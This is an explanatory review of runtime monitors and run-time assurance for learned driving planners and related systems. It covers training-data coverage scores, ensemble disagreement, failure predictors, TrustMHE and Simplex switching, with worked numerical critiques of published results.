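A simple way to check whether a planner has been trained on a kind of situation is to count how often it occurs in the training data. Braat and colleagues turned each recorded scene into a knowledge graph, which consists of labelled nodes joined by labelled links. The nodes are lane segments of at most 10 metres, connectors at junctions, lane markings, pedestrian crossings, the vehicle itself and other road users. The links show, for example, which lane leads into which and which lane a car is on. They took a snapshot every half second from part of the nuPlan recordings, which gave 72,480 scenes for Boston and 179,144 for Singapore, or about 10 and 25 hours of driving.

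A database query then searches each graph for nine patterns, called sub-scenes. The vehicle may be driving on a straight road, approaching an intersection, crossing one, or approaching a pedestrian crossing. It may be entering a roundabout, driving on it or leaving it. Another vehicle may be driving ahead of it or behind it. Several patterns can hold at once, and their combination defines the scene's type. If the training data contain c scenes of the same type, then

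Coverage = min(n, c)/n,

where n is the number of examples that the developers consider enough. With n = 2,000, a type with 1,200 examples has a coverage of 0.6, and every type with 2,000 or more has a coverage of 1. The count can expose gaps that total mileage hides. The vehicle is entering a roundabout in only 130 of the Singapore scenes, so the coverage of such a scene would be at most 0.065.

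Braat and colleagues assume that complex scenes take more examples to learn. Their complexity score is the average of three numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One counts the different kinds of things in the scene, another counts obstacles such as cones and barriers, and the third rises with the vehicle's speed and the closeness of other road users. The result is

Competence = Coverage × (1 − Complexity).

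The measure of closeness is the average of e^(−|x|) and e^(−|z|), where x and z are the distances ahead and to the side, so it can score a distant car as closer than a nearby pedestrian. If the distances are in metres, a car 50 metres ahead in the same lane gets 0.5, while a pedestrian 3 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side gets 0.05. A weight for the type of road user then changes both numbers, but the pedestrian's weight would have to be ten times the car's to make them equal.

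The product also ranks scenes in a questionable way. A scene type with coverage 0.6 and complexity 0.3 has a competence of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a fully covered type with complexity 0.6 has 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. The planner is therefore rated slightly more competent on the type with too few examples. Complexity in the nuPlan scenes reaches only about 0.55, but the same reversal can still occur. Coverage of 0.7 and complexity of 0.3 give 0.49, while full coverage and complexity of 0.55 give 0.45.

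This ordering is defensible if the complex type has only just reached n examples. If it has fifty times as many, the ordering looks wrong. The formula caps the count at n before it applies the penalty for complexity, so a type with complexity 0.6 can never score above 0.40, however much data the developers collect. It would fit the reasoning better to apply the cap last:

Competence = min(1, (c/n) × (1 − Complexity)).

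With n = 1,000, a type with complexity 0.6 would still score 0.40 at 1,000 examples but would reach 1 at 2,500. Braat and colleagues acknowledge a closely related flaw: a scene with complexity 1 always has a competence of 0. They want to change the formula. A crowded junction may call for extra caution because a mistake there could hurt more people, but that risk is separate from whether the planner has learned the scene.

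To test the score, Braat and colleagues trained a planner based on the AutoBot architecture on the Singapore data and ran it on Boston recordings. The correlations between competence and four measures of planning error were between −0.087 and −0.103. The negative sign is as expected, and chance alone would rarely produce such values, but a correlation of −0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in error. One of the four measures, the miss rate, is the share of scenes in which the planner's best candidate path ended more than 2 metres from where the driver went. It even rose from the lowest band of competence to the middle one. In one scene with low competence, the planner correctly predicted that the vehicle would remain stationary behind the vehicle ahead.

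Braat and colleagues suspect that the nine patterns leave out things that matter for performance. For example, the patterns don't record which side of the road traffic drives on, so a straight street in Boston counts as fully covered by straight streets in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Each graph also shows a single moment, so a pedestrian about to step into the road looks the same as one who has just arrived at the kerb.

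### Estimating what is still unseen

A scene type that doesn't occur in the training data has a coverage of 0. The Good–Turing rule estimates how often a vehicle will meet such types. It goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N₁ types occur exactly once among N recorded scenes, then

P(the next scene is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁/N.

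If 200 of 100,000 recorded scenes are the only examples of their types, about 0.2% of new scenes will be of unseen types. This is because a recorded scene chosen at random has a 0.2% chance of sharing its type with none of the other 99,999, and a new scene has almost the same chance of matching none of the recorded scenes.

Like a test score, the rule assumes independent draws from one distribution. An estimate from Singapore therefore can't be applied to Boston, and snapshots taken every half second are far from independent. If a vehicle waits ten seconds beside some unusual roadworks, it records 20 scenes of one type. That type then doesn't count towards N₁, although it occurred in only one drive, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting the drives in which each type occurs, instead of the scenes, avoids this. Suppose the 100,000 scenes come from 500 short drives, and 50 types occur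 in only one drive. A drive picked at random then contains on average 50/500 = 0.1 types that no other drive contains, so developers should expect about one unseen type in every ten new drives.

The estimate also depends on how narrowly the types are defined, and very different estimates could each be correct for their own list of types. Nine yes-or-no patterns allow at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations, many of them impossible, such as entering and leaving a roundabout in a place with no roundabout. After 179,144 scenes, few of the possible combinations are likely to be missing, so N₁/N would be close to zero. If the types also included the weather, the exact speed and the position of every pedestrian, nearly every scene would be unique, and the estimate would approach 100%.

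To judge a planner, each type should group scenes that require the same driving. The nine patterns often fail to do this. For example, a straight road with a burning car on it still counts as "straight road". About 3% of the Singapore scenes matched no pattern, and Braat and colleagues label them all "unknown". One of these scenes appears to show the vehicle in a car park. How reassuring a low Good–Turing estimate is therefore depends on how well the types are chosen. Even with good types, it estimates the rate of unseen situations, not the rate of bad plans.

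### Robust Imitative Planning

An ensemble of networks can measure how closely a planned action matches the training data without any list of types, because the networks' disagreement can serve as a novelty score. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) also uses this disagreement to choose the plan, in a method called Robust Imitative Planning.

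Each of K networks learns from its own random resample of the expert's drives. For any candidate path y in a scene x, network k computes log qₖ(y | x), the logarithm of the probability density it gives to an expert driving that path. The planner then looks for the path whose worst score is best:

y* = arg max over y of (min over k of log qₖ(y | x)).

When the vehicle has a destination, another term favours paths that end near it. The novelty score is the variance of the K scores for the chosen path.

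Suppose three models score plan A at −1, −1 and −9, and plan B at −4, −4 and −4. The average is −3.67 for A and −4 for B, so a planner that uses the average picks A. The worst score is −9 for A and −4 for B, so a planner that uses the worst score picks B. The variance of the scores is about 14 for A and zero for B. Because the scores are logarithms, the third model assigns A a likelihood about 3,000 times lower than the other two do. A likelihood that low still pulls down the average of the logarithms. If the third score were −11, A's average would drop to −4.33, and both rules would pick B.

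Under the worst-case rule, one badly trained model can block a good path that all the others score highly. If all the models are wrong in the same way, no rule for combining them will help. The models in an ensemble trained only in Pittsburgh might all give high scores, with hardly any variance, to keeping right on an empty street in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Braat and colleagues also object that ensembles and similar methods require changes to the model and much more computing time.

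Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator to test the method. All planners learned from a rule-based autopilot's drives in one simulated town. They then had to handle hills, roundabouts and turns that weren't right-angled, none of which occur in the training drives. A trial succeeded if the vehicle reached its destination without a collision or a traffic violation. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Filos and colleagues report.

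| How the planner scores a path | Abnormal turns (70 trials) | Hills (40 trials) | Roundabouts (50 trials) | All 160 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | 52 (74%) | 28 (70%) | 10 (20%) | 90 (56%) |
| Best score in the ensemble | 48 (69%) | 30 (75%) | 3 (6%) | 81 (51%) |
| Average score | 59 (84%) | 39 (97.5%) | 19 (38%) | 117 (73%) |
| Worst score | 61 (87%) | 35 (87.5%) | 21 (42%) | 117 (73%) |

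Both robust rules clearly beat the single model, but they tied with each other over all 160 trials. The worst-case rule was ahead by two trials on turns and two on roundabouts, and the averaging rule was ahead by four on hills. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using several models, and these trials give little reason to prefer the worst-case rule to the averaging rule. The worst-case rule did slightly better on recorded drives in Boston from the nuScenes collection. Its path was on average 3.29 metres from the recorded one, compared with 3.39 for the averaging rule and 3.64 for a single model. But Filos and colleagues couldn't control how those recordings were divided between training and testing, so the comparison may not involve unfamiliar scenes.

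Roundabouts remained hard for every method, and the worst-case rule failed in 29 of 50 trials. Strong results in ordinary testing did not carry over to these trials. Two earlier planners had solved a standard CARLA challenge almost perfectly after training in the same town, but they succeeded in only 8% and 20% of the roundabout trials.

To test whether disagreement warns of a crash, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes for each method that ended in a crash and looked at the scores from 4 seconds earlier. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not. A second version of the planner, AdaRIP, hands control to an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, then updates its models with the expert's demonstration. It resembles DAgger, except that the expert is consulted only when the models disagree. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the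 number of demonstrations, but the method needs many of them and is prone to losing earlier skills as it learns new ones.

Filos and colleagues suggest a softer alternative to the single worst score: the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share of cases. For the worst two of the three models above, plan A averages −5 and plan B −4, so B still scores higher. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) describes a newer planner that limits this average and also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. It estimates uncertainty with a perception network instead of an ensemble of planners. The network is trained by evidential deep learning, so it outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible answers rather than a single answer. In its developers' comparison, the planner was the only method that moved safely in out-of-distribution scenes without additional training, and it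 wasn't overly cautious in familiar ones.

### Checking the scene and the plan together

A planner can produce a bad plan in a familiar scene, and it can assign high confidence to its plan in a scene unlike any in its training data. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the scene and the plan separately. The paper tests its monitor on four learned planners using nuPlan recordings, which are labeled with 73 scenario types. The planners were trained only on the more common half of these types, which makes up 95% of the data, and the rarer half counted as out-of-distribution.

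The scene check applies flow matching to the planner's latent representation. A network learns a rule that moves random points, step by step, until they are distributed like the latent representations of the training scenes. Following the rule backwards from a new scene's representation gives an estimate of the probability density at that point. The monitor combines this estimate with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

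The plan check is a small failure predictor that estimates the risk that the planned path will cause a collision or leave the road. Since real violations are scarce, it learns from distances. A set of circles approximates the vehicle's outline, and a path is penalised whenever the centre of a circle would come closer to an obstacle or the road's edge than the circle's radius. The penalty rises exponentially as the distance to an obstacle shrinks, and linearly as the distance to the road's edge shrinks.

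Averaged over the four planners, the scene check separated rare types from common ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on replayed recordings. When the planner drove in simulation, the AUROC was 0.83 if other road users ignored the vehicle and 0.82 if they reacted to it. The best older method scored about 0.76 in each setting. The slight drop when the planner drives is consistent with it creating some unfamiliar situations itself, but the differences are small. The plan check reached 0.73 to 0.76 for collisions that were the vehicle's fault and 0.78 to 0.79 for leaving the drivable area. The monitor took 3 to 11 milliseconds per scene, while the planners produce a new plan every 50 milliseconds.

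These AUROC values overstate how useful the scene check would be on the road. When other road users reacted to the vehicle, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scenes also accepted about 61% of rare ones. Out of 10,000 scenes at the natural frequency, about 500 would be of rare types, and the check would flag roughly 190 of them, along with 475 familiar scenes.

Wang and colleagues then combine the two checks and treat a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the plan is certain. In one of their examples of a familiar scene with a bad plan, the vehicle collided while turning left in dense traffic, even though the planner had trained on that situation. Together the checks caught 90.5% of the situations that Wang and colleagues call potentially unsafe, compared with 65.7% and 55.3% for two older methods. As with any monitor, judging this result also requires the false-alarm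 rate.

The 90.5% figure can't show that a poor match leads to bad plans, because Wang and colleagues classify every out-of-distribution scene as "potentially unsafe", even if the vehicle drove through it without any violation. Such scenes contribute 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, while violations in familiar scenes contribute only 1.2. Someone who already believes that a planner shouldn't be relied on in unfamiliar scenes will still count all of these as successes.

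## The view that trust should follow predicted failure

People who think trust should follow predicted failure want a runtime monitor to reject an output when it is wrong enough to cause harm, and to accept it otherwise. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they don't count a scene as unsafe merely because it is unlike the training data. A network can be right or wrong about both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so there are four cases.

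| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | The car ahead brakes at a traffic light in clear weather, and the planner brakes too. | On an ordinary street at noon, the perception component misses a bus straight ahead, and the planner keeps its speed. |
| **Unfamiliar situation** | A carnival float, which appears in none of the recordings, crawls along the road. The network labels it a lorry, and the planner stays safely behind it. | The planner drives close past a burning car because the lane beside it is clear. |

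A perfect novelty monitor would accept both cases in the upper row and reject both in the lower row, while a perfect failure predictor would accept the left column and reject the right. Their results differ for the float, where the novelty monitor stops the vehicle unnecessarily, and for the bus, where it accepts a dangerous plan because the input closely matches the training data. Errors like the missed bus can have many causes, including misleading shortcuts that the network learned from its training data.

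### Out-of-model-scope detection

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give this view a formal target. Let f(x) be the network's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and an ideal monitor rejects exactly those inputs. The scope is specific to one network, so retraining changes it, whereas whether an input is OOD depends only on the task and the training data.

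The vehicle can't compute the correct output, Ω(x), while driving, because if it could, it wouldn't need the network. Developers can, however, run a monitor on labelled recordings and count how many of the network's errors it rejects. Guérin and colleagues want them to evaluate every monitor this way, whatever technique it uses. A Mahalanobis distance may turn out to detect errors well, but in their view developers should test it on errors rather than on its ability to tell one collection of images from another.

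They also object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. One of their networks classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. As they brightened the photographs in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It isn't clear at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, but it is clear whether each answer is right or wrong. This argument works better for labelling photographs than for planning, where a path half a metre from the human driver's may be an error or another good way to drive.

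They took three public image collections and made nine sets of unfamiliar images for each. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a network. With two networks, this gave 54 tests. They knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the network got every one wrong and the detector caught all of those errors. But in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the network's total errors, because those errors were on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and rejected many correct answers.

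The 7% figure depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a network errs on 6.3% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 unfamiliar images, it catches 100 of 730, or about 14%. On roads where unfamiliar scenes are rare, most errors could therefore occur in familiar scenes, unless the network is almost perfect on them.

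The choice of grading also changed which monitor looked best. Of six published monitors, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images. It learns the range of internal values that the network produces for each class and rejects anything outside that range. Guérin and colleagues then improved a simple version of it by leaving out the training images that the network misclassifies (127 of 50,000 for one network). The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra work, and it would make no sense if the goal were to describe the training data.

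### Prediction errors that affect the vehicle's plan

Some prediction errors do no harm. Suppose the prediction component expects a nearby car to stay in its lane, but the car turns. The error is dangerous if the car turns into the self-driving vehicle's lane. If the car turns the other way, the prediction is just as wrong, but the road is clearer than the planner expected. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, count a prediction error as a failure only when it makes things worse for the vehicle's own plan.

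Their monitor uses the planner's cost, a number that rises when, for example, the vehicle comes too close to others or brakes uncomfortably. The prediction network supplies M possible futures, and the planner computes the cost of each. When the predicted moment arrives, the monitor computes the cost of what actually happened and ranks it among the M predicted costs. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as the (n + 1)th highest of them. Suppose that the designers want alarms only when the actual cost lies in the worst fraction p of the predicted distribution. The chance of a wrong alarm is then at most

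Σ (from i = 0 to n) C(M, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(M − i),

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the M futures. For p = 0.05 and n = 0, this is 0.95^M, so 59 futures keep it just below 5%. The matching limit on missed alarms is 1 minus the same sum, here about 95%, so the theorem can't promise a low rate of both errors at once.

In practice, the monitor's rates of false alarms and missed errors were both fairly low. Farid and colleagues ran a planner through 260 nuPlan scenarios and labelled 2,568 prediction periods by hand, using plots of the predicted and actual paths. They found harmful prediction errors in 3.5% of the periods. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.946. At its best threshold, it raised false alarms in 8.4% of harmless periods and missed 7.9% of harmful ones, or roughly 208 false alarms for 83 errors caught. A simpler monitor, which raised an alarm whenever a road user did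 something the prediction network had considered unlikely, had an AUROC of 0.693.

They also ran the monitors on 3,890 prediction periods from human drives without a collision. The likelihood monitor flagged 58.5% of them, while the cost-based monitor flagged 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its setting. Surprising behaviour on the road is evidently common and mostly harmless, so a monitor that responds to surprise alone will often interrupt good driving.

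The cost-based monitor needs no examples of failure and takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, because the planner has already computed the predicted costs. But it raises an alarm only after the other road user starts doing something unexpected. It also relies on the perception component for the actual situation, so a pedestrian whom perception misses doesn't raise the cost. And someone has to decide how large a rise in cost counts as a failure. A setting meant to keep missed alarms below 5% missed 13.9%, because the person labelling the data also counted less extreme rises as failures.

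### How a failure predictor is trained

Farid and colleagues rank costs and train no extra network. A failure predictor in the narrower sense learns from the driving network's own mistakes. Developers first freeze the driving network's adjustable numbers. They run the network on recordings for which they know the right answers and store part of its latent representation h for each output. They then label each output, for instance with 1 for a harmful error and 0 otherwise. Finally, they train a second, usually smaller network g so that g(h) estimates the probability of a harmful error. On the road, the vehicle already computes h, so g adds little computation.

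Because serious errors are rare, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, cause errors on purpose. They started with 4,110 small images of German speed-limit signs, of which a frozen sign classifier read 98% correctly. They added haze and blur at five strengths each, which gave 25 versions of the whole set and 102,750 images. For haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

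x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C,

where ε sets the strength. At ε = 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.2 under a haze of 0.9 becomes 0.55.

They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version. They labelled the 15 versions with at least 70% accuracy as fit for normal driving, the seven between 40% and 70% as requiring a lower top speed, and the three below 40% as requiring the vehicle to stop or hand over to a person. A second network learned to assign single images to these three groups and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "normal driving".

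Each label applies to a whole set of images, so a hazy image gets the same label whether or not the classifier read the sign in it correctly. The monitor therefore learned to recognise levels of haze and blur that tend to cause errors, rather than individual errors. Vardal and colleagues also split the images into training and test sets after degrading them, so both sets contain the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. The 92% doesn't measure how the monitor would respond to low sun or a cracked lens.

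Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, predict failures of individual plans with their RiskMonitor, which works with a frozen end-to-end planner. They label a plan a collision if it would have brought the vehicle within 1 metre of another road user, given how road users moved in the nuScenes recordings over the next three seconds, so the label includes near misses. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans from four planners got this label. Xiong and colleagues predict whether there is a collision rather than the size of the planner's collision penalty, because the penalty measures overlap and ignores speed, which makes it a poor measure of crash severity.

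The simpler version of RiskMonitor takes as input a latent representation of the vehicle's plan and one of each nearby road user. The fuller version adds the positions of each road user's predicted path relative to the plan. It computes a risk for every road user and includes the highest one in its score, since a collision with any one of them is a failure. Safe plans far outnumber dangerous ones, so Xiong and colleagues split the safe plans into several groups and train one monitor on each group together with all the dangerous plans. They then average the monitors' results.

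On recordings held back from training, the fuller version had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 for the four planners, and the simpler version had 0.82 to 0.88. For UniAD, one of the planners, an ensemble of five retrained copies reached only 0.82, even with a handwritten collision rule added. Generic uncertainty therefore seems to predict collisions less well than a monitor trained on them. The monitor's false-alarm rate is still far too high for a vehicle in service. At one false alarm every two minutes, the fuller version caught only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, and at one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. The held-back recordings contain only about 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to measure performance at one false alarm per hour.

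Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitor to the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images from real recordings and sets up imminent collisions. UniAD alone collided in 63.9% of runs. When the fuller monitor could stop the car, the rate fell to 23.7%.

| Type of collision threat | UniAD alone | With the simpler monitor | With the fuller monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary road user | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
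| Road user from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming road user | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

This is good evidence that a planner's internal numbers contain usable warnings that the planner doesn't act on. But every run contained a threat, so the test barely penalizes needless braking.

### TrustMHE

A vehicle can also check a learned component against the component's recent record. Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen do this in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) for a network that predicts the paths of other road users. They argue that developers build such networks to generalise, so a departure from the training distribution does not necessarily make the predictions worse. Their method, TrustMHE, measures prediction errors directly. It is named after moving horizon estimation, a control engineering technique that repeatedly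 compares a model's output with measurements over a sliding window of recent time.

At each step, the software takes the predictions from a short time ago and measures how far the other road users have since strayed from them. The network gives several candidate paths for each road user, so the average error d counts each path according to the network's confidence in it. The software then updates the network's reliability weight ω:

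ω(new) = 0.25 · ω(old) + 0.75 · 2/(1 + eᵈ).

If d stays at 0, ω moves towards 1. If ω is 1 and d jumps to 2, ω drops to 0.43 at the next update and to 0.29 at the one after. The published formula for d also divides by the number of candidate paths, six. If the confidences add up to 1, d = 2 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 metres, so ω falls a long way only after large mistakes.

The planner computes a traffic cost for each possible path twice. One cost uses the learned predictions, and the other uses a fallback model in which every road user keeps its present speed and steering. The blended cost is

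ω · (learned cost) + (1 − ω) · (fallback cost).

Suppose ω = 0.3 and a path has a learned cost of 10 and a fallback cost of 40. The blended cost is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 40 = 31, so the planner chooses a second path that costs 20 under both models. At ω = 0.9 the first path would cost only 13, and the planner would choose it instead. The two paths cost the same at ω = 2/3. The vehicle can therefore become more cautious gradually, without switching suddenly between driving modes.

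Ullrich and colleagues tested this in a closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's actions changed what happened next. The scenarios included overtaking, a junction and city traffic. Runs continued after a crash, so one run could include several. The 144 runs without TrustMHE averaged 1.74 crashes each, and 36% had none. The 720 runs with it averaged 1.06, and 51% had none. The vehicle completed about 73% of its route in both cases, so the drop in crashes didn't come from standing still.

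Half the runs still contained a crash, so either the scenarios were hard or the planner was weak. The experiment also compares TrustMHE only with the learned predictions alone, not with a fixed weight or the fallback model alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from estimating reliability and how much from adding a second model. Since ω depends on past errors, it stays high until the first bad prediction has proved wrong.

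### A comparison on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the threat they address. ODD monitors check the stated operating conditions. OOD monitors, using only the input, look for inputs that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs of error in the network's internal values or its output. Under this scheme, a Mahalanobis distance in the driving network's latent representation is an out-of-model-scope monitor, although most of the literature calls it OOD detection. The distance depends on both the input and how the network processed it, so an alarm can't show which was unusual.

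They tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The OOD monitor checked whether four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, fell within their range in the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor was a version of Outside-the-Box, which they fitted only to correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues had recommended. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data, and the network made an error on about 20% of the images.

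| Monitor | Errors rejected per 100 images | Correct outputs rejected per 100 images | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A monitor that rejected images at random would have a share of about 20%, so the ODD and OOD monitors hardly did better than chance at finding errors on these images. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about as many errors while rejecting less than half as many correct outputs. Combining all three caught nearly half of the errors but rejected correct outputs on almost a third of all images. Dario and colleagues accept that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems. Their OOD monitor was deliberately simple, so a better novelty score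 might have improved the results.

### Failure predictors on unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to this view is that the failure predictor is itself learned. If its training recordings contain no burning cars, it may not give a high estimate g(h) when the vehicle encounters one. The predictor may then fail in the same situations as the network it is meant to check.

Dario and colleagues found signs of this when they corrupted the runway images. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about 20% of the errors on clean images, 12% with mild random noise, and 6% with severe noise, when the network failed on 82% of the images. On strongly brightened images, however, it caught 34%. The OOD monitor caught every error on the noisy images, but only because it rejected practically all of them, including the two thirds of mildly noisy images that the network handled correctly. With medium frosted blur,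 both monitors caught 16% of the errors.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar result in robotics. It compares failure detectors for robots whose networks turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Two of the detectors learned from labelled failures. Another estimated the robot's progress on its task and learned only from undisturbed runs. The progress detector beat both supervised detectors on each kind of disturbance they had not trained on, whether noise, colour changes, blur or hidden objects, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98. Training on past failures apparently gave no advantage in detecting a new kind of failure.

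Dario and colleagues reply by putting the monitors in series. The ODD and OOD monitors first remove inputs that are clearly strange, and the out-of-model-scope monitor then checks the rest, which resemble its own training data. They thereby concede that similarity matters, but only as a condition for trusting the failure predictor. Putting the monitors in series also brings back the novelty check's needless rejections.

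*VLA-Scope* (2026) keeps the two stages. One model detects that a robot's situation has changed, and a second estimates the risk of failure from then on, so the system doesn't reject an input merely because it is unfamiliar. In 1,400 runs under unfamiliar conditions, the robot succeeded 751 times, so refusing every unfamiliar case would have blocked more than half of the runs unnecessarily. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when objects were in new positions to 77.5% when the camera had changed. The AUROC for predicting failure rose from 0.69 after 10 actions to 0.85 after 60, but a car in traffic may not have time to wait for the better estimate.

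Monitors that compare predictions with later events, such as TrustMHE and the cost-based monitor of Farid and colleagues, avoid part of the objection because they don't use a second network trained on errors. They can detect bad predictions about a kind of vehicle that nobody has recorded before, as long as the perception component tracks it.

More varied training may also help. *FARM* (2026) describes a failure detector that uses the internal state of a frozen world model, a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will develop. The detector's average AUROC on new runs was 0.63 after training on one task and 0.85 after training on seven. But the test appears to use the same seven tasks, so some of the gain probably came from training on more of the test tasks. Xiong and colleagues report that the latent representations of driving planners contain patterns specific to each recorded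 drive, which may make a monitor less accurate on new drives. They leave open whether more varied recordings would reduce that loss of accuracy.

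## The view that trust should rest on checks outside the learned components

Novelty scores and failure predictors both depend on recordings, so people who favour outside checks want a safety argument that holds even if the recordings were poor. They let the learned planner propose any path, without trying to work out how far to trust it, and have separate software check each proposal before it reaches the controls. Engineers write this software by hand and can verify it. If it passes on only safe commands, a bad plan may make the ride slower or less comfortable but shouldn't cause a crash.

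Much of this thinking comes from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue to introduce run time assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The pilot was the component that nobody could verify in that case, and Auto GCAS contains no neural network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers run time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

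### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers call the method run-time assurance, and a common form of it is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a learned planner, normally does the driving. A simple backup controller can do little more than reach a safe state, for instance by braking to a standstill, but engineers can verify it. Switching logic chooses between them many times a second:

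1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switching logic uses a model of the vehicle's motion to predict where the command would take it by the next check.
3. It tests whether the backup controller, starting from there, could still keep the vehicle within every safety limit.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately.

The test in step 3 covers future states because a vehicle can be within all its limits and already be unable to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. Or suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 51 metres away, and its backup controller brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. With ten checks per second, the car would travel 2 metres before the next check, leaving only 49 metres, so the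 backup has to brake now.

In mathematical terms, the constraint set C_A contains every state x that breaks no limit. The safe set C_S is a part of it that the vehicle never has to leave:

if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

If the vehicle starts in C_S and the switching logic keeps it there, it never breaks a limit, whatever the complex controller outputs. This argument doesn't depend on training data. The size of C_S depends on the backup controller, so stronger brakes let the planner drive closer to the wall. Instead of switching completely to the backup controller, some designs change the planner's command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle safe. If the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² but the safe maximum is 0.5 m/s², the vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

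Hobbs and colleagues conclude that developers needn't repeat the safety verification when they change the complex controller. This would save a lot of testing for a company that often retrains its planner. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the guarantee fails if the real vehicle departs significantly from the model, and say developers should still have some confidence in the complex controller.

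### The Collins taxiing demonstration

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) describes a working example from the aerospace company Collins. A neural network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering uses this estimate. The aircraft must stay on the pavement without stopping unnecessarily on the runway. According to Assured Autonomy, the research programme's site, the team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

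Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline by other means. One adds up velocity measurements from GPS. Another finds the painted line in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection. The third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, usually GPS. The vision monitor takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position. The inertial monitor is the last resort, probably because its errors grow fast. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

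A contingency manager uses the selected estimate to decide whether the aircraft should continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the software meets them. The proofs cover the decision logic but not the accuracy of the GPS signal.

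To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and did so again when a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon. Demonstrations like these show that the design can work, but they don't give a failure rate.

The system also checks the network's input for novelty so that the aircraft can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. A good match with the training data helps to release the brakes. A wrong score presumably does less harm in this role, since the other monitors keep running.

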